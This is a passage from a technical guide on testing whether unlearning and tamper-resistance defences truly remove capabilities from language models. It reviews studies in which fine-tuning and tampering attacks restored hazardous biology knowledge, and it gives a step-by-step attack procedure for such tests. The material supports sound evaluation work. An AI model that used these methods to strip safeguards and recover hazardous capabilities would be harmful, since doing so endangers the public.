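A Llama model unlearned with a different method, LLMU, is harder to interpret. The web training raised its biology accuracy from 3.0 to 72.7 percent, slightly above the original 71.0. But unlearning had also cut its MMLU score from 65.1 to 51.2. Doshi and Stickland's table of results after the web training covers only the target subjects, so we can't say how much of the gain came from repairing general damage.

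The unrelated text must get as many training steps as the target text. *BLUR* (2025) found that even barely relevant text partly reversed unlearning, but that more relevant text worked better. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the datasets in that comparison differed in size, so one pass through each gave the model more steps on the larger ones. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and tested the model after each step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

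They then tested whether retraining on the same subject or on the same sentence form restored more forgotten knowledge. They trained a Llama model to forget ten fictitious authors and tested it by asking for their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, while the second needed only a few updates to restore them. Practice with the question format couldn't have supplied each author's exact name, so the names must still have been in the weights.

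On a four-option test, practice with the format can raise the score by itself. The tester should therefore train the restricted model on two unrelated datasets, one of plain prose and one of questions laid out like the test, and train the never-taught reference on both too. If the reference gains as much as the restricted model, the improvement is not evidence of a hidden skill. *When Forgotten Facts Return* reports that, in image classifiers, training only on retained data revived the forgotten classes in most unlearned models but not in a model that had never learned them.

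A skill may still be there even if fine-tuning on unrelated text doesn't restore it. In a test by Xu and colleagues, a method that updates only selected weights cut target accuracy from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and retained accuracy from 65.5 to 51.4 percent. Fine-tuning on unrelated text raised these only to 31.5 and 53.5 percent. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but this test used no target text. In their main experiments, which used other methods, a tenth of the target text was enough to restore performance.

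### Refusals, garbled replies and wrong answers

A score well below chance on a four-option test suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge is lowering it. After unlearning with LLMU, Doshi and Stickland's Llama model scored 3.0 percent on hazardous biology, but 59.4 percent on the questions it actually answered. Dividing the first score by the second shows that it answered about one question in 20.

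The tester should count at least three kinds of failure separately:

- A refusal, such as "I cannot answer that", points to a withheld skill or to training that made the model refuse.
- A garbled or wrongly formatted reply points to damage or to an unfamiliar format. The tester can give retained questions in the same format to see whether the problem is general.
- A clear but wrong answer is the only one of these that suggests missing knowledge, and even then the model may have learned to answer wrongly.

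Garbled replies can contain traces of what the model knows. The paper on the mean teacher algorithm includes a reply to a question about three German nuclear plants that had closed. The unlearned model gave two invented names, then part of the third plant's real name, then a remark that nobody knows how many reactors there are. The example was chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often such traces appear.

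Accuracy on answered questions has its own bias, because the model may answer only the questions that are easy for it. A near-chance score on answered questions also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. With RMU, the same Llama model answered about 36 percent of the biology questions and got 29.6 percent of those right, close to guessing, but after training on web pages it scored 72.0 percent overall. Counting unanswered questions separately from wrong answers still helps the tester choose what to try next.

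### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer claims to have removed Python from a model. A tester fine-tunes three models on the same 200 solved exercises and gives each of them 100 new ones. The restricted model rises from 12 correct to 58, and a never-taught reference rises from 10 to 31. The unrestricted twin ends at 66. The gap recovered, measured against the twin's final score, is

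restricted model: (58 − 12) / (66 − 12) = 85 percent

never-taught reference: (31 − 10) / (66 − 10) = 38 percent

In the reference, a model that had never seen Python gained about 21 points from 200 exercises. The restricted model gained 46, so about 25 of its points probably came from something it already had. That 25-point difference is about three standard errors if the four scores are independent, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Repeating the training would show how much the result varies between runs.

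The twin gets the same training so that its score is a fair ceiling. If the twin had scored 60 before training, using that score as the ceiling would put the gap recovered at 96 percent. But the exercises helped the twin too, perhaps by showing it the expected layout, and that part of the restricted model's improvement shouldn't count as recovery.

The tester still has to check scores on the retained subjects. If the restricted model scored 70 on them before and after, as the twin did, there was no general damage to repair, and the extra 25 points are good evidence that the model kept some skill in Python or something closely related.

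A second invented model also starts at 12 on Python. The tester fine-tunes it only on encyclopedia articles that contain no code. Its Python score rises to 45, and its retained score rises from 52 to 68. The articles can't have taught it Python. If the never-taught reference stays near 10 after the same training, most of the ability behind the 33-point gain must already have been in the weights, and the developer's claim to have removed Python is wrong.

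The model's initial score of 12 on Python also made the restriction look more selective than it was. Suppose the twin scores 66 on Python and 70 on retained subjects after reading the same articles. The restricted model has then closed 16 of the 18 points between it and the twin on retained subjects, and 33 of the 54 on Python. Its general ability is almost back to normal, but it is still 21 points behind on Python. Those 21 points are a better estimate of the Python-specific deficit than the original 54.

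The scores don't show how much of the 33 points came from repairing general damage and how much from undoing a shallow suppression of Python. To estimate the split, the tester could damage the twin, for example by deleting random weights, until its retained score matches the restricted model's 52. If the twin's Python score falls only to 50, general damage explains a small part of the restricted model's drop to 12, and suppression explains most of the rest. If it falls to 15, the restriction may have done little more than cause general damage.

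Unrelated articles alone raised the score by 33 points. If the tester had started with the 200 Python exercises and seen the score rise from 12 to 58, it would have been natural to credit the exercises with all 46 points, including those 33.

### When the test does the damage

The fine-tuning used to test recovery can also harm the model, which makes a restriction look more durable than it is. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, six removal requests with gradient difference at their highest learning rate hardly affected the model, which still scored 77.0 percent on the target text and 64.0 percent on retained text. Fine-tuning on the target text should have helped, but the scores fell to 61.6 and 54.4 percent. Someone who saw only the final target score, 17 points below the original model's, might have concluded that the knowledge was hard to recover, even though the model still had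 most of it before fine-tuning.

The fall in the retained score suggests that the training went wrong. Giving the original model the same fine-tuning could have confirmed this. If that model also dropped well below its starting score, the training settings would be the cause, and the result would not be evidence about the restriction. An excessive learning rate is the most likely cause, so the tester should try several rates and discard those that harm the original model.

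A small training set brings a different risk, because after many passes through 200 exercises a model can memorize the solutions and get worse at new problems. The loss on the training exercises then keeps falling while the loss on exercises set aside for checking starts to rise. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery often peaked partway through training and then declined, so a single test at the end can miss the peak. They report the highest score from any step, which is reasonable for finding a hidden skill if the tester chooses the step using one set of questions and reports the score on another. The tester needs to use the same procedure for the twin and the reference.

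Training on one subject can also make a model forget others, including the reading and reasoning that the target task needs. Mixing in retained text, as Shilov and colleagues did, helps prevent this. But such a mixture can also repair general damage, so the tester should do a separate run that trains on the retained text alone for the same number of steps. The difference between the two runs shows what the target text added.

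The patterns below apply when every model in a comparison gets the same training and the tester scores each one on the target and retained subjects before and after that training.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The target score is low, and near and far retained scores match the twin's | The restriction is selective, but the skill may be either withheld or missing. |
| Target and near retained scores are low, and far retained scores are normal | The restriction has spread to neighbouring subjects. |
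| Target, near and far scores are all low | General degradation explains at least part of the low target score. |
| Most replies are refusals or garbled, and the clear answers are well above chance | The model still has some of the knowledge but withholds it or can't express it reliably. |
| Unrelated text raises the target score, retained scores were already normal, and the reference doesn't gain | A shallow suppression was hiding the skill. |
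| Unrelated text raises target and retained scores, and the reference doesn't gain on the target | The skill was in the weights, behind general damage and perhaps also suppression. |
| Unrelated text raises the restricted model's and the reference's target scores equally | Both models learned the test format. |
| Unrelated text restores retained scores but leaves the target score low | The remaining shortfall is specific to the target, though target examples may still reverse it. |
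| Target examples help the restricted model much more than the reference, and retained scores stay level | The restricted model kept part of the skill or a closely related one. |
| Target examples help both equally | The examples taught the skill, and there is no sign of a head start. |
| The restricted model learns more slowly than the reference | General damage or built-in resistance to fine-tuning is slowing it down. |
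| The twin gets worse during the same fine-tuning | The training settings are damaging the models, and the tester should change them and repeat the test. |

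## How hard must the testers push before a failure counts?

Suppose a tester tries 300 prompts and ten fine-tuning runs on a restricted model, and it still writes no working Python. The best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since an untried prompt or fine-tuning run might have done better. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so testers can't search them all.

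A failure to recover a skill becomes useful evidence when the testers state how hard they tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can judge whether a burglar would have longer than that, but can't conclude that the safe is impossible to open.

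For a restricted model, the budget covers the number of prompts and training runs, the number of examples and tokens in each run, the compute, and the testers' expertise. Expertise is the hardest to put into numbers, but testers can at least report whether they knew how the restriction worked and designed attacks against it.

The tester then compares this budget with what a realistic adversary has. A visitor to a shop's website might try a few dozen prompts, whereas someone who downloads the weights can keep trying for years, using methods developed after the testing ended. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who has the weights but limited compute, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, which is far more than 500 steps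 would take, because that person could train an unrestricted model instead.

### Two defences that failed when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues retested two defences whose developers had published claims of this kind. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. Its developers applied it to hazardous biology knowledge and, according to Qi and colleagues, claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

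Repeating the same attacks was enough to break both defences. The original test code for RepNoise didn't shuffle the training examples, so every run was identical. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as the same Llama model without RepNoise. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, whose developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45 percent. When repeated, each attack raised the score above 60 percent at least once, close to the unprotected model's score. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had probably reported their runs accurately but done too few.

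A new random seed doesn't always produce a different run. Qi and colleagues found that a software library used in TAR's code could undo the data shuffling and override the tester's seed, so they had to shuffle the data beforehand to be sure the order changed.

Small changes to the training settings had similar effects. Both defences were weaker when Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own code. They also found that in some failed attacks on TAR, the loss jumped in the first few steps. They suspect that very large updates were breaking the model before it could learn anything. So they lengthened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, from 30 steps to 100, and let the rate decline gradually afterwards. This attack consistently restored most of the biology score.

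Training an adapter instead of all the weights also largely defeated TAR, as its developers had already reported. But their main table gave an average over all 28 of their attacks, of which only two used an adapter and 20 were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and an average can hide it. If two attacks raised the score to 65 percent and the other 26 left it at 28 percent, the average would be under 31 percent.

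In both cases, the defence had hidden abilities without removing them. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text its developers had meant it to retain restored most of its hazardous biology score. For RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples undid most of the protection. An earlier version of the TAR model improved from about 25 percent to over 45 percent without any further training, when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers.

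They also found that 75.3 percent of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. Because this overlap affects both the defence and the attack, it could bias the result in either direction.

TAR's developers have since narrowed their claims. Their second version of the model fixed the weakness to chat formatting but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. In the current version of their paper, they cite Qi and colleagues and thank them for discussions. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, average each attack over several seeds, and acknowledge that robustness varies when the attacker trains an adapter. They report an average biology score of 35.2 percent after 26 attacks, compared with 64.9 for RMU. TAR also lowered accuracy on retained subjects by an average of 10.6 points across three hazardous domains.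 RepNoise's lead author, Domenic Rosati, later worked with Che and colleagues on a study in which RepNoise failed again.

### What fine-tuning can tell a tester who can only prompt

Che and colleagues tested whether the success of some attacks predicts the success of others. They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods, all targeting hazardous biology, and saved eight versions during training with each method, which gave them 64 models. They added a public TAR model and ran 11 attacks on each model. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, changed the activations or the weights, and three of these were forms of fine-tuning.

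The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for six of the eight methods, using the best version of each model. The last column is a conversation score, which shows general damage to the model. ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject.

| Method | Before attacks (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
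|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Prompting raised the circuit-broken model's score by only two points, so a tester limited to prompting might have concluded that the biology knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score by 40 points. Even the small gains from prompting are doubtful evidence of recovery, because the best prompt attack also added five points to the score of the model without unlearning.

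Fine-tuning also took little compute. The most compute-intensive prompt search needed between 5,120 and 25,600 passes through the model, while a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. According to the paper, every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes some with 50 steps and 400 examples.

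TAR's score of 36 percent shows how much a result depends on how long the testers train. Che and colleagues trained for at most 50 steps, while Qi and colleagues trained for 1,000 and got above 60 percent. The two groups may not have tested the same TAR model, so the number of steps might not explain the whole difference. TAR's low conversation score is another reason not to count it as a success here.

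The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning result is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could bring out, although it was too low for five models.

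The prompt attacks mostly succeeded and failed on the same models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so trying five of them gives a tester much less evidence than five independent tests would. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the best prompt attack's success improved the prediction modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

All the models behind these figures came from one base model, and many were versions of each other, so there were far fewer than 65 independent cases. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different set of biology questions from the UK AI Security Institute. Success on one test of a subject may therefore be weak evidence of success on another.

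A tester with only a chat window should report the result as a test of prompting and avoid claims about what the weights contain. If possible, the tester should ask the developer to run the fine-tuning tests or provide access to a fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning tests are useful even when the public will never get the weights. Che and colleagues compare them to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load.

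### A procedure for the training runs

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched many more training settings than Qi and colleagues did. In *TamperBench*, they tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests under nine attacks, and searched over 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

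The following procedure uses these lessons to test a claim that a model lacks Python.

1. **Set the rules in advance.** The tester chooses a threshold for success, such as closing 80 percent of the gap to the unrestricted twin, and a maximum budget. The rules should also limit the damage to other skills. Hossain and colleagues accepted only attacks that lowered general knowledge scores by at most 10 percent. Without such a limit, their search could select models that agreed to harmful requests but had lost much of the ability to help.
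2. **Start with a positive control.** If the attack fails on a password-locked model, it needs more data or better settings before the main test.
3. **Search for a learning rate separately for each model.** Five rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, each about three times the last, are a reasonable start. If the loss jumps in the first steps, as it did with TAR, the training has failed and the tester should repeat it with a longer warm-up.
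4. **Train all the weights in some runs and an adapter in others.** TAR held up much better against the first than the second.
5. **Repeat the best settings with at least five seeds.** The tester should check that the order of the examples really changes, and report the best run as well as the median.
6. **Save the model throughout training.** Saving it each time the number of training tokens doubles shows when the skill returned, and makes it possible to catch a peak before the score falls again.
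7. **Keep a set of test problems untouched until the end.** The tester uses them only once, on the final choice of settings and saved version.

With five learning rates, two kinds of training and two seeds, the search takes 20 runs. Repeating the two best settings with five new seeds adds ten. These 30 runs take little compute if each uses only a few hundred exercises. But O'Brien and colleagues' attack with 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two processors, so 30 such runs would take three weeks on the same hardware. Testers can save time by searching with shorter runs, but they may miss settings that only work well in long runs.

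The final runs should also combine attacks, because the filtered and circuit-broken model in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning and reference text separately but not together.

### What the numbers of successes and failures mean

If every attempt fails, the tester can still calculate how high the success rate might be. With a true success rate of p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

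upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

After 300 failed attempts in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1 percent. An attacker who succeeds at that rate still has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 300 attempts. After five failed training runs, the upper bound is 45 percent, and getting it below 10 percent would take 29 failed runs in total.

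The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and rewording makes little difference, the tester effectively has about 30 attempts and an upper bound near 10 percent. The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt the tester made, so 300 failed requests in plain English don't bound the success rate of an automated search or of fine-tuning.

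Large searches create the opposite problem, because picking the best of many runs favours lucky scores, just as picking the best saved version does. Suppose 40 training runs all produce models that guess on 200 four-option questions. Each model's expected score is 25 percent, with a standard error of about three points, but the best of the 40 will score about 32 percent on average. That model's expected score on 200 new questions is still 25 percent.

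One correct program that is too complex to write by luck is enough to disprove a claim that a model can't program at all. But if the model wrote only one correct program in 100 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. At a success rate of 1 percent, a user would need 230 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one correct program, so the tester should also report the success rate per attempt.

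A rare success matters more in fine-tuning than in prompting. If a prompt works once in 100 attempts, the attacker may have to make another 100 for the next task. But if one training run in five restores the skill, the attacker can keep the weights from that run and use them for every later task. Averaging the five runs would understate this risk, so Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case for the defence.

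### When to stop

Any capable model will learn the skill from enough target-domain data, so a tester can't keep going until the restriction breaks and then call it a failure. The result should instead be a curve of score against budget. The invented figures below come from a test of a model whose developer claims to have removed French, and show the percentage of sentences each model translates correctly. The unrestricted twin reaches 75 percent, and the tester has set the threshold at 60 percent.

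| French training text | Restricted model, median of five runs | Restricted model, best of five runs | Never-taught reference, best of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sentences | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 100,000 tokens | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 million tokens | 22 | 41 | 12 |
| 10 million tokens | 61 | 68 | 45 |
| 100 million tokens | 73 | 74 | 73 |

If the tester had stopped at 100,000 tokens, the restriction would have looked sound. At a million tokens, the restricted model's best run scores far above the reference model, so the restricted model has probably kept some French. It passes the threshold between one and ten million tokens, while the reference model needs between ten and 100 million. At 100 million, the two models score about the same, which shows only that both can learn French.

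The tester can stop when the restricted model passes the threshold, because the cost of restoring the skill is then known. The tester can also stop once the reference model, which never had the skill, has reached the threshold and the restricted model has not. Undoing the restriction then costs an attacker at least as much as teaching the skill from scratch, and more training is unlikely to reveal a hidden skill. If the money runs out first, the tester should report the highest budget tried and leave the rest of the curve blank.

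These figures may be somewhat reassuring for a company that limits each customer of its fine-tuning service to 100,000 tokens, as long as customers can't get around the limit with several accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, the domain restriction offers little protection, because anyone can download ten million tokens of French and train the model on them.
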